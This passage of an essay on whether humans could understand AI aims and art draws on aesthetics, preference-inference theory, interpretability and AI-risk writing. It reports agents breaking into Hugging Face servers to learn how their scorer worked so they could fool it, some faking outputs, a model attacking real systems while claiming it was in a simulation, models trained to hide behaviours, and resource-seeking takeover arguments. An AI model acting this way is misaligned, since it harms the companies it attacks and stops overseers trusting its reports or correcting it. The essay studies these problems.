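So a person could know exactly what category a machine's work belonged to and still misjudge it. If seeing its real qualities takes a perceptual skill that humans can't acquire, they will respond to the wrong features and may find a violent piece restful. Nick Zangwill thinks Walton overgeneralises. On his view, a flat guernica and Picasso's painting are equally lively, though the first may be lifeless for a guernica and the second lively for a painting. But he limits this claim to abstract works that don't depend on their context,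 and accepts that the category can matter for others.

People might also fail to notice that a work exists. *Art and the anthropologists* discusses whether living cows could be works of art in a society with no general word for art. The Dinka of South Sudan, for instance, prize cattle for the patterns on their hides, but a visitor might see only a herd. AI systems could similarly create art by varying the delays between the messages they send one another. An engineer monitoring the messages would probably attribute the delays to a busy network.

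Savčić applies Walton's conditions to AICAN, an image generator whose training penalised it for imitating established styles. She argues that its images have no correct category, since no artist intended them for one and they don't fit any that society recognises. She would therefore call them aesthetic objects, which people can enjoy as they enjoy things in nature, but not artworks. If she is right, people can't be missing the correct way to see these images, because there isn't one. But an AI with artistic aims of its own could intend its work for a category that other AIs recognised, and humans could then see the work in the wrong category.

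### Unfamiliar music and bowerbird displays

People can learn to perceive works in categories that were foreign to them. In Balinese gamelan orchestras, many instruments come in pairs, with one tuned slightly higher than the other so that their notes shimmer. A listener brought up on the piano may hear this as bad tuning, but it is standard for a gamelan. Students in Los Angeles have been learning to play gamelan since the late 1950s, and with enough practice the shimmer becomes part of the sound they expect. Walton adds in *Aesthetic Properties* (2020) that people with such training come to perceive works in the new category automatically, not only when they choose to.

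This is a good reason not to assume that unfamiliar art is beyond us. However, listeners in Bali and Los Angeles have the same kind of ears and memory. Practice would not help someone whose ears couldn't register the shimmer. It also wouldn't help much with a piece whose theme returned after ten million notes, since at ten notes a second a listener would have to recognise it nearly twelve days later.

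Male bowerbirds make displays for female bowerbirds, an audience no human belongs to. *How do great bowerbirds construct perspective illusions?* describes how a male builds an avenue of sticks up to a metre long and covers the ground at each end with tens to hundreds of grey and white stones, shells and bones. He tends to put smaller objects nearer the avenue and larger ones farther away, which changes the perspective for a female watching from inside. Among satin bowerbirds, a related species, males have more success with females if they decorate with blue objects, according to *The sexual selection of creativity*.

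By Hume's reasoning, the qualified critics of a bower are female bowerbirds. A biologist can partly predict which bowers they will prefer by counting the blue objects in each, even if blue shells don't appeal to her. It is less clear what the birds experience. *Expanding Aesthetics* quotes the biologist John Endler's claim that great bowerbirds "are artists, judge art, and therefore have an aesthetic sense", but also says we can't know whether a bird takes satisfaction in a well-made nest.

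People could recognise bowers as displays because they could watch females inspect them and choose a mate. Another clue is that a performer's state may differ when it has an audience. *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* discusses experiments that found such a difference in male zebra finches when another bird might evaluate their song.

Even with these clues, people can miss part of a display. Biologists had long studied bowers as visual displays when *Acoustic effects complement visual displays of Great Bowerbird bowers* (2024) examined them as both visual and acoustic signals. An AI audience that showed no outward reaction would give humans far fewer clues than a bowerbird does.

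### Images that machines make for machines

AI systems can already make pictures that only other AI systems look at. For *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, a study in the journal *Patterns*, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected Stable Diffusion XL, which turns text into images, to LLaVA, which describes images in words. They used each description as the next prompt. They did 700 runs of 100 rounds each, with seven settings for the models' randomness. Bluewin's *Not creative at all* reports that the team started from 100 different prompts but ended up with just 12 motifs.

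The motifs included stormy lighthouses, palatial interiors and Gothic cathedrals. Hintze and his colleagues called the results "visual elevator music". According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the same thing happened with four other image generators and four other describers, and with longer prompts. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched to a different motif after several hundred rounds, but the new one was also generic. Hintze mostly blames the training data, because its millions of images share the kinds of subject that people like to photograph.

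The loop itself probably contributes, because a short description leaves out most of what is unusual about a picture and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is typical. If each round kept 90 percent of the unusual detail, only about 0.003 percent would be left after 100 rounds. The process can be much faster. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) ran similar loops on pictures of people showing different emotions, and from the second round each image was generally very similar to the one before.

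A reader of Walton might suspect that humans call these pictures generic only because they perceive them in the wrong category, but the design of the loop makes this unlikely. If the lighthouses were like guernicas, their artistic interest would lie in tiny differences that the models notice and we don't. Only a description in ordinary words passed from one round to the next, so any pattern hidden in the image would have been lost unless the describer had put it into the text.

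A strange picture would not be good evidence of alien taste. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tested the image generator Midjourney with prompts it didn't recognise. It often produced the same few pictures, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The woman appeared in response to quite different prompts, which suggests that she was just what the model produced when a prompt gave it little usable information. Someone who saw only one of these pictures would not know this, and might look for a private symbolism in it.

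None of these models had learnt to make pictures for a machine audience, and the describer in Hintze's loop did not select which pictures to keep. So the studies are evidence against seeing current machine images as alien art, but they don't test what an AI would make if it had artistic aims.

### AI writing that expert readers prefer

AI systems can do much better when they imitate particular human artists for human readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write up to 450 words each in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. In one condition, the models received only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. Readers then compared a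 human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which. The 28 writers served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers.

The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI excerpt, after converting the study's odds ratios into percentages.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
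| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |

The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. When they compared the quality of human writing with writing by the AI that had only received instructions, agreement was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hume would have expected practised critics to agree more, although people from similar writing programmes may also have learnt the same preferences.

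The extra training made the AI's writing more popular and harder to recognise as AI-written. A detection program classified 97 percent of the texts produced without the extra training as AI-written, but only 3 percent of those produced with it. So the experts came to prefer the AI's writing once it had lost most of the traits typical of AI text. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones might need less extra training to reach the same standard.

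Success of this kind shows that an AI can meet a human standard, but not that it has artistic aims or makes art for other AIs. An engineer could build a bower that female bowerbirds preferred to any male's without sharing their taste for blue shells. The experts' dislike of the earlier texts doesn't show that machines would have enjoyed them, either. One fault the experts disliked was cliché, which the models had presumably picked up from people.

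## Working out a system's aims from its behaviour and its internals

A biologist who sees female bowerbirds choose males with blue decorations will conclude that the females like blue. She assumes that they choose what they like, but they would behave exactly the same way if they disliked blue and made the wrong choice every time.

Nobody believes this about bowerbirds, but their behaviour alone can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about an AI that tries to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies equally to people watching an AI.

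### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. Its *reward function* scores every action in every situation, and represents what the agent wants. Its *planner* turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts from it.

Suppose an AI mathematician always keeps the shorter of any two proofs it finds. At least three explanations fit.

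| Explanation | Score for keeping the shorter proof | Score for keeping the longer proof | How the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants short proofs and is competent | 1 | 0 | It takes the highest score |
| It wants to avoid short proofs and gets everything wrong | −1 | 0 | It takes the lowest score |
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | A fixed rule tells it to keep the shorter proof |

Watching the AI for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still fit. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can assume any planner.

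The two explanations also predict the AI's current behaviour equally well, but they predict different behaviour if engineers correct its mistakes in planning. The competent AI would go on keeping short proofs, while the incompetent one would start keeping long ones. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who knows only the agent's behaviour can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

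When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation that includes a planner and a reward function already contains the agent's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour. A few more lines of code can turn the behaviour into a trivial explanation, such as "score 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else". The trivial explanations are therefore never much longer than the simplest one available. The opposite of a good explanation is hardly longer either, because it only adds two minus signs.

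The true explanation of a person's behaviour may well be longer than the trivial ones, because it has to say which actions were mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people wanted would have to separate the appeal of the chocolate from the effect of the irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that such details make true explanations long, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language to make any given explanation very short.

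Simplicity is still useful for prediction. Someone who has seen the AI keep the shorter proof a thousand times can reasonably expect it to do so again. But they would expect the same if they believed that the AI wanted to avoid short proofs and always failed.

### Assumptions that observers have to add

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. These can't come from observing behaviour alone. The most basic assumption is that agents usually act in ways that get them what they want, which rules out the hypothesis that bowerbirds hate blue. This assumption needs qualifying because people also fail. A man who loses a chess match didn't necessarily want to lose, and we judge whether he did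 by relying on further assumptions about how people play when they are tired, careless or outmatched.

These assumptions vary even among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Observers have much less basis for such assumptions about an AI. Training that rewarded success does not prove that a powerful system is competent at pursuing its aims, because the training rewarded only successful behaviour, and a system with the opposite aims that always made the wrong choices for achieving them would behave just as successfully. It would be strange for training to produce both reversals, but saying so is already a judgement about which minds are likely.

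Assumptions about what agents are likely to want are even weaker here. Suppose the AI keeps the shorter of two proofs 98 times out of 100. An observer may conclude that it prefers short proofs and made two mistakes. But it may instead value a feature that short proofs usually have, and that only the longer proof had in those two cases. If people have no concept of that feature, the observer can't consider this explanation, and she will dismiss the two exceptions as errors even though they are the only cases that might have shown her she was wrong.

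### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could study the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, as well as their behaviour. Each agent had been assigned to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when the agents broke into another company's servers, most of them seemed to want to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as one might guess.

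By the time of the attack, the agents had already found a way to work out the hidden data without doing the exercise properly. They believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained improperly. Many also believed their exercise was impossible, in which case there was no proper solution to steal. Knowing how the scorer worked might have let them fool it.

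The agents seem to have been mistaken about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any check of this kind, so the agents could have passed simply by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew this and assumed the agents did too would have found the attack baffling. The attack makes sense only given both the agents' aim and their false belief, and the investigators learnt about that belief from the agents' written reasoning.

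METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
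| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 is too small to show which reason mattered more. When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR adds that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted records of earlier attempts for something other than copying a solution. So METR's conclusion is probably right for the group as a whole, but much less certain for any particular agent.

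The investigators also said they did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and it made several errors that they did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained outputs that the agents had faked, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

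The agents' interest in the scorer was instrumental, and the most obvious explanation is that they wanted to pass their own exercises. Yet some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. One agreed to end its run for an experiment, though it still had a very large budget for further work, after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent called off a risky experiment after estimating that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit.

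The first agent may have cared about the others' success, taken their messages as instructions, or followed a habit from training. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but looking into this was outside the inquiry's scope.

### When written reasoning misleads

Pierucci and colleagues describe a case in which a model's stated beliefs were unreliable. Anthropic had told its models that they were working in a simulated network, but a mistake in the set-up let them reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, even as evidence against this accumulated. If it had believed this, making it clearer that the systems were real should have stopped its attacks, but did not reliably do so. Anthropic revised its first account of the incident and warned against inferring the model's beliefs from its written reasoning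 alone. Studies of the model's internals gave weak evidence that it sometimes sounded more certain than its internal state warranted.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, written reasoning is also behaviour. It is unusually informative, because a model trained on human writing will often use words such as "want" and "because" as people do. But an observer who relies on it is again assuming something about the kind of mind that produced it.

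The language agents use may also change. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents learnt to communicate in human language and were then trained to succeed at a joint task. Their messages remained useful to one another but drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints to prevent this. The messages between the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already hard to read. METR noticed that agents often seemed to understand immediately messages that appeared to contain too little context for anyone to follow, perhaps because the agents were copies of similar models doing similar work.

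### What looking inside can add

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how internals could help reveal a system's aims. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Her call could serve either of two aims that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he does hold them.

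We could determine what Alice wants from how she decides. If she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win.

This works only if we know which quantity inside Alice stands for her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a label in a program might not mean what it appears to. A trained network has no labels, so investigators have to work out what its quantities represent before they can use them to identify an aim.

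### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test their methods of investigation on models they have trained to hide known behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, using four training recipes for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained all the models not to confess.

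An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if another model judged that at least one guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator could do besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
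|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Give the model many unfinished texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Have it write many messages in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Write the opening words of many of its answers | 51.6% |
| Adjust its internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods all used another model to generate a wide range of prompts. Tools that examined or changed the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learnt from examples of the behaviour. Trying to make models more honest worked less well than chat alone.

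Part of the difficulty was using what the tools found. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that the investigator sometimes neglected a useful tool, couldn't separate a clue from the noise, or saw the clue but failed to turn it into a guess. A stronger investigator might do better on all of these. But if it lacked the concept a clue pointed to, reasoning better with the concepts it had would not be enough to reach the right guess.

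Every planted behaviour had a description in English, which the scoring required because someone had to compare each guess with an answer. Half of the models had learnt their behaviour from about 40,000 invented documents that described it, and these were much easier to investigate than the models that had learnt from examples. Using unfinished texts, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on the models trained on documents, perhaps because a model that has read a description can sometimes be led to repeat it. Nobody could write such documents about an inexpressible aim, so anyone looking for one would face the harder kind of investigation.

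The audits also looked for behaviours, which need not be aims. With chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. A model can defer to users out of habit, without representing deference as an aim, and an investigator who guessed deference would be scored as correct whether it was a habit or an aim.

### Studying a representation before naming it

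Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the network rather than from a human concept such as deception. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs reliably, find out what it does, and only then ask whether people have a concept for it.

To find out what the pattern does, they would change it, as in the steering test. If Z is the strength of the pattern and Y is something measurable about what the model does next, the pattern has an effect when

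P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" means that the researchers set the strength themselves instead of waiting for it to vary. According to the formula, raising it by δ changes how likely the outcomes are. Y doesn't have to mean anything to people, as long as the researchers can measure it consistently. For example, it could be whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter *a*.

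Almost any disturbance will change what a network does, so researchers would also have to add random patterns of the same size and check that these have different effects. They would need to test the pattern on fresh data, because a search through 10,000 useless patterns will turn up about 100 that pass a test with a 1 percent false positive rate.

A pattern that passes these checks is a candidate for a xeno-representation if its effects stay the same but attempts to interpret it give weak or inconsistent answers. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that responds to a broken promise in a dialogue, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might describe all four as "an expectation that turns out wrong", but the network might be grouping them by something more precise that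 the phrase only approximates.

This example is hypothetical, like the others they offer, and nobody appears to have confirmed a xeno-representation yet. Pierucci and colleagues say that Anthropic's incident is not evidence of one. Since researchers have mostly searched for human concepts, the lack of examples is only weak evidence that there are none, but it gives no reason to think there are any. Confirming one would also be difficult, because failed attempts to describe a pattern don't show that later attempts will fail.

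One way to measure such failures is a method that Pierucci and colleagues describe. One network puts another's internal state into words, and a third tries to reconstruct the state from the words alone. A poor reconstruction suggests that the words left something out, but that may be because the network that wrote them described the state badly. A good reconstruction is not conclusive either, because the writing and reconstructing networks might have developed a private code that carries the missing information in odd choices of wording.

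Even a confirmed xeno-representation might only be a step in a calculation. To show that it was part of an aim, researchers would need evidence that the system was trying to bring something about. They could block the system's usual way of producing the outcomes associated with the representation and see whether it found another. If it reached those outcomes by many different routes, and changing the representation redirected its efforts, it would pass the steering test. Researchers would then know that the system had an aim, roughly how strongly it pursued it, and which outcomes satisfied it in the cases they had tried, even if they could not say what the aim was.

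### Asking a model what it knows

If investigators can't put a representation into words themselves, they might train a model to do it. In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a basic obstacle to this, which they called the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still showed it. The AI might represent the theft internally, while people watching the video would believe the diamond was safe.

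One could train another network, the reporter, to answer from the AI's internal state whether the diamond is still there. People would mark its answers in all the cases they could check. The reporter might learn to report what the AI's internal state encodes about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods would give the same answers except when the video misled everyone, and in those cases nobody could mark the answer correctly. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, behaviour in the cases people can check would not show which method the reporter had learned.

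This difficulty arises even though everyone understands the question about the diamond. If an aim were inexpressible, people couldn't even phrase the question. A trustworthy reporter would still be very useful, because people could ask it whether the AI was pursuing anything besides its assigned task. A truthful "yes" would reveal an unrecognised pursuit, even if the reporter couldn't usefully explain what it was.

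### Whether different minds form the same concepts

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to hope that translation will usually be possible. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but their individual movements make almost no difference to anything on the other side of the room. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information that matters at a distance. Any mind that has to predict what the air will do therefore has a reason to track these quantities and ignore the rest.

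If Wentworth is right, many of an AI's aims would concern things that people already have words for, though the aims could still seem pointless, as the pebble-sorters' aim does. It is less clear what the hypothesis implies about pure mathematics, where no physical distance removes the details and an AI could build on definitions that nobody else had any use for. It is also less clear what it implies about art made to suit one particular kind of mind.

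Experiments on neural networks provide indirect evidence. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared which items different networks treat as similar. Two networks agree about a picture of a lighthouse, for instance, if both place it closest to the same pictures of cliffs and harbours. More capable networks tended to agree more, even when one had learnt from images and the other from text. The team suggested that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. But agreement between image and text models was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the team left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

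Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić later challenged the strongest version of this claim. After they corrected the similarity measures for model size, the evidence that networks converge on the same overall arrangement of items was much weaker, but different networks still placed the same items close together.

Neither result would show that the networks' concepts are human. Pierucci and colleagues point out that independently trained networks could converge on a distinction that people don't make. Like separately trained AI critics, the networks may agree only because they learnt from much the same human material.

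Pierucci and colleagues also describe the hypothesis that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains, while features found in only one network may not. If so, convergence between networks would be a sign that humans can understand a concept, and the best place to look for xeno-representations would be among the features that other networks lack.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

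People can sometimes learn a concept that a machine found first. AlphaZero taught itself chess, as it did Go, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human player. In a 2025 paper in the journal *PNAS*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not have, and tried to teach some of them to four leading grandmasters.

The researchers began with AlphaZero's search through possible moves. They compared its internal states along a good line of play with those along a worse one to find patterns that distinguished the two. They then compared these patterns with AlphaZero's representations of human games, and kept those that human games did not account for well. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each pattern, and kept the pattern only if that version improved on positions it hadn't seen.

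The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. They then studied similar positions with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final test than in the first. They had learnt mainly from examples, without a definition in words.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers had also discarded every pattern they couldn't teach to another network, which made success more likely. The result suggests that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts they could learn.

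The players also had unusual advantages. They had spent their lives on chess, and they knew that every concept was there to help AlphaZero win, so they could ask what each move achieved. Someone trying to learn an unfamiliar final aim from examples could not rely on this. If an AI sought patterns that it labelled "florn", she might learn to identify them as reliably as the AI did. She could then state its aim, by the standard that applies to the pebble-sorters, but she might still have no idea why it wanted those patterns.

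## What follows if humans cannot understand an AI's aims

Someone who could recognise florn patterns but not see their appeal would still have to decide how to respond to an AI that wanted them, as would someone who knew only that the AI was pursuing something. They could leave the AI alone if its pursuit was harmless, or support it if the pursuit was good. Otherwise they would have to try to direct the AI away from the pursuit, perhaps without being able to say what it was.

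### Whether an abstract aim would be harmless

A powerful machine could harm people in pursuit of a mathematical aim, even though proving a theorem hurts nobody. In Minsky's thought experiment, a machine turns the Earth into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It calculates that more computers would improve its chances, and that cities and farms are using the materials and electricity it needs. It has no hostility toward people, but its aim doesn't include protecting cities or farms, so it has no reason to spare them.

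Minsky's machine is an example of instrumental convergence. Bostrom discusses five means that help with almost any final aim: survival, keeping one's present final aims, better thinking, better technology and more resources. People who know virtually nothing about an AI's final aim can therefore still expect it to seek computers and a power supply, whether that aim is florn or digits of pi.

There are exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent with a reliable adviser may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent without easy ways to gather resources may not try to. Some aims also concern only how a system does its other work. For example, an AI might aim to give every paragraph of its business reports a prime number of letters. It can satisfy that aim as fully with ten reports as with ten billion, so it has no reason to want more computers unless it wants to write as many such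 paragraphs as possible.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed signs of instrumental convergence. Cotra said they seemed to think "we should increase our capabilities, our knowledge, our freedom of action" more than models had in earlier cases of cheating.

The argument for digits of pi, which never run out, may also apply to a theorem, because an AI could keep working after it has found a proof. Bostrom illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep counting and testing them, because it can never be completely certain that it made no mistake.

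Suppose Minsky's machine is 99.9999 percent sure that its proof is correct. That leaves a one-in-a-million chance of error, perhaps from a flaw in the checker or a faulty memory chip. Suppose also that if there is an error, each further check finds and repairs it half the time. If a correct proof is worth 1 to the machine, the nth further check is worth

10⁻⁶ / 2ⁿ

The first check is worth one two-millionth. Each later one is worth half as much as the one before, but the value never reaches zero. If the machine loses one billionth by running each check, it stops after nine, because the tenth would be worth slightly less than that. If it loses nothing, it never stops checking and always has a use for more computers.

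Whether something is a loss to the machine depends on its aims. If it cares only about the proof, it loses nothing when a hospital goes without electricity, and it has no other use for the electricity. A human mathematician stops checking because she wants other things too, such as dinner. A language model that had picked up many preferences from human writing might stop for similar reasons, although more resources could then help it with its other aims. An AI that was content with 99.9999 percent certainty would stop at once. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule out such an AI, but developers can't simply set a trained model to be content with that level of certainty.

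### Minds that withdraw

In fiction, very intelligent machines sometimes lose interest in us. Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* is about a computer that the American military builds for strategic planning but that does not care about strategy. It lectures scientists on the limits of the human mind, then falls silent. In *Her*, Samantha compares her boyfriend to a book that she loves but now reads very slowly. In the lines Horgan quotes, she says that the spaces between the words are "almost infinite". Banks's Minds have their imaginary universes. The humans in such stories may lose a teacher or a companion, but the machines do not take the Earth from them.

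Even a program that explores imaginary places has to run on real computers, though the stories assume that a life of pure thought needs few physical resources, or at least none that humans are using. Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without rivals would want only enough computing to run its mind and some virtual reality. More computing would let it think faster and for longer, and it could use spare resources for backups and defences. Once it could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single successful launch could eventually bring it the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to protect it.

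Impatience wouldn't necessarily keep an AI from collecting resources. An AI that cared less about things the later they happened would give less weight to resources it might collect in the distant future, but also to what it would have to give up then to collect them.

Mathematics could use up any amount of computing. If an AI multiplied its computing power by a billion billion, a naive search for subset sums could handle lists with only about sixty more numbers in the same time. Horgan also recalls that in 1988 the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined our descendants turning the whole universe into a thinking machine that always had new worlds to explore. Such a machine would be as contemplative as Samantha, but it would leave no resources for anyone else.

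Withdrawal is more plausible if an AI can easily get what it needs elsewhere. Only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI with factories in space could give up that share and lose almost nothing. But Yudkowsky has pointed out that an AI that placed no value on humans would have no reason to give up even that much. If it collected all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked it.

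The AI would also have to use machines on Earth to get into space, and during that time people might still be able to switch it off or build a rival. Bostrom adds in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an AI and are certainly physical resources. So an AI might leave us alone, but we shouldn't expect it to just because its interests are abstract.

### Worth that humans cannot see

A pursuit that humans cannot understand might still be worth the enormous resources it uses. Bostrom gave a reason to take this seriously in "Transhumanist Values", an essay from the early 2000s. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships. Our brains presumably limit us too, so the thoughts, feelings and activities open to us are only a small part of what is possible. It would be surprising if that small part included everything worthwhile.

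Bostrom supports this with the philosopher David Lewis's account of value. Something is a value for a person if she would want to want it if she knew it thoroughly and were thinking as clearly as possible. By this standard, she might already value a kind of music that human ears can't hear. But Bostrom was writing about enhanced humans, who might grow into new tastes gradually. If she could know florn thoroughly only by becoming something like the AI, it is doubtful that the person who then approved of it would still be her.

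A chimpanzee's failure to understand a human activity doesn't show that the activity is worthwhile. The chimpanzee would probably be as baffled by people playing slot machines as by a string quartet. The comparison with chimpanzees is persuasive because humans can hear what is good in the quartet, and so can tell that a chimpanzee who finds it pointless is missing something.

Humans' failure to see the point of an AI's pursuit is evidence about its worth only if worthwhile pursuits are harder or easier to understand than worthless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible pursuits are worthwhile, and humans would see no point in 90 percent of either group. Then 90 worthwhile pursuits and 810 worthless ones would baffle them, so a baffling pursuit would still have a one in ten chance of being worthwhile. The AI's own praise for a pursuit would not help much, because it would probably praise the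 pursuit whether or not it was worthwhile.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses chimpanzees as a warning about advanced AIs, which he compares to a second intelligent species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He finds that prospect scary in itself, though he admits the argument is far from airtight. Human music has done nothing for chimpanzees, and people have cut down much of their forest for timber and farmland. An AI's pursuit could likewise be as good as the best human music and still be terrible for everyone who cannot appreciate it.

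In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), Paul Christiano asks when people should be happy to hand the universe to an AI that doesn't share their aims. He thinks optimists compare such AIs to children, and imagine them spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. He finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximises its own strange kind of profit. We might not understand either kind of AI, or be able to tell which one we had built.

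A reply, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suggests that people often give such futures a low value because they picture a stereotypical AI that makes paperclips. That may well be true, but imagining an AI that writes symphonies instead doesn't make one more likely. Evidence about the AIs people actually build would help show how likely it is.

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* highlights Christiano's distinction between an AI that wants good things and an AI that deserves moral concern because it can suffer. A pebble-sorter would be distressed to see someone kick over its heap, whether or not prime heaps are worth making. Similarly, if an AI enjoyed florn, its enjoyment might be good even if the patterns weren't. People could recognise that without understanding florn, but they would need to know whether the AI enjoyed anything. Christiano warns that developers will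 soon be able to make AI systems very good at seeming sympathetic, so a system's manner would be poor evidence of whether it enjoys anything.

He does think some unaligned AIs would deserve our trust. His example, which he admits is crazy, is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of the Earth. People could test how its members would treat another civilisation in a similar position, and hand over control only if they behaved well. He doubts that details such as slightly smaller planets would make their lives less valuable than ours. People would base their trust on the civilisation's history and conduct, so nobody would have to understand its art.

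For unaligned AIs in general, Christiano guessed that letting them flourish on their own terms would recover about 25 percent of the value people lose by failing to align them. He said that with more thought his estimate could fall to 0 or rise above 90 percent.

One reader of the essay argued that modern life would horrify a caveman because we live without caves, campfires or hunting. The reader added that we have better shelter and more food, so we have pursued many of the caveman's own values more successfully than he did. An AI's future might shock us in the same way. Another reader replied that we differ far less from a caveman than from the minds that might exist after genetic engineering or mind uploading. The caveman's case is also encouraging because someone could explain houses to him, so it is a poor guide to aims that nobody could explain to us.

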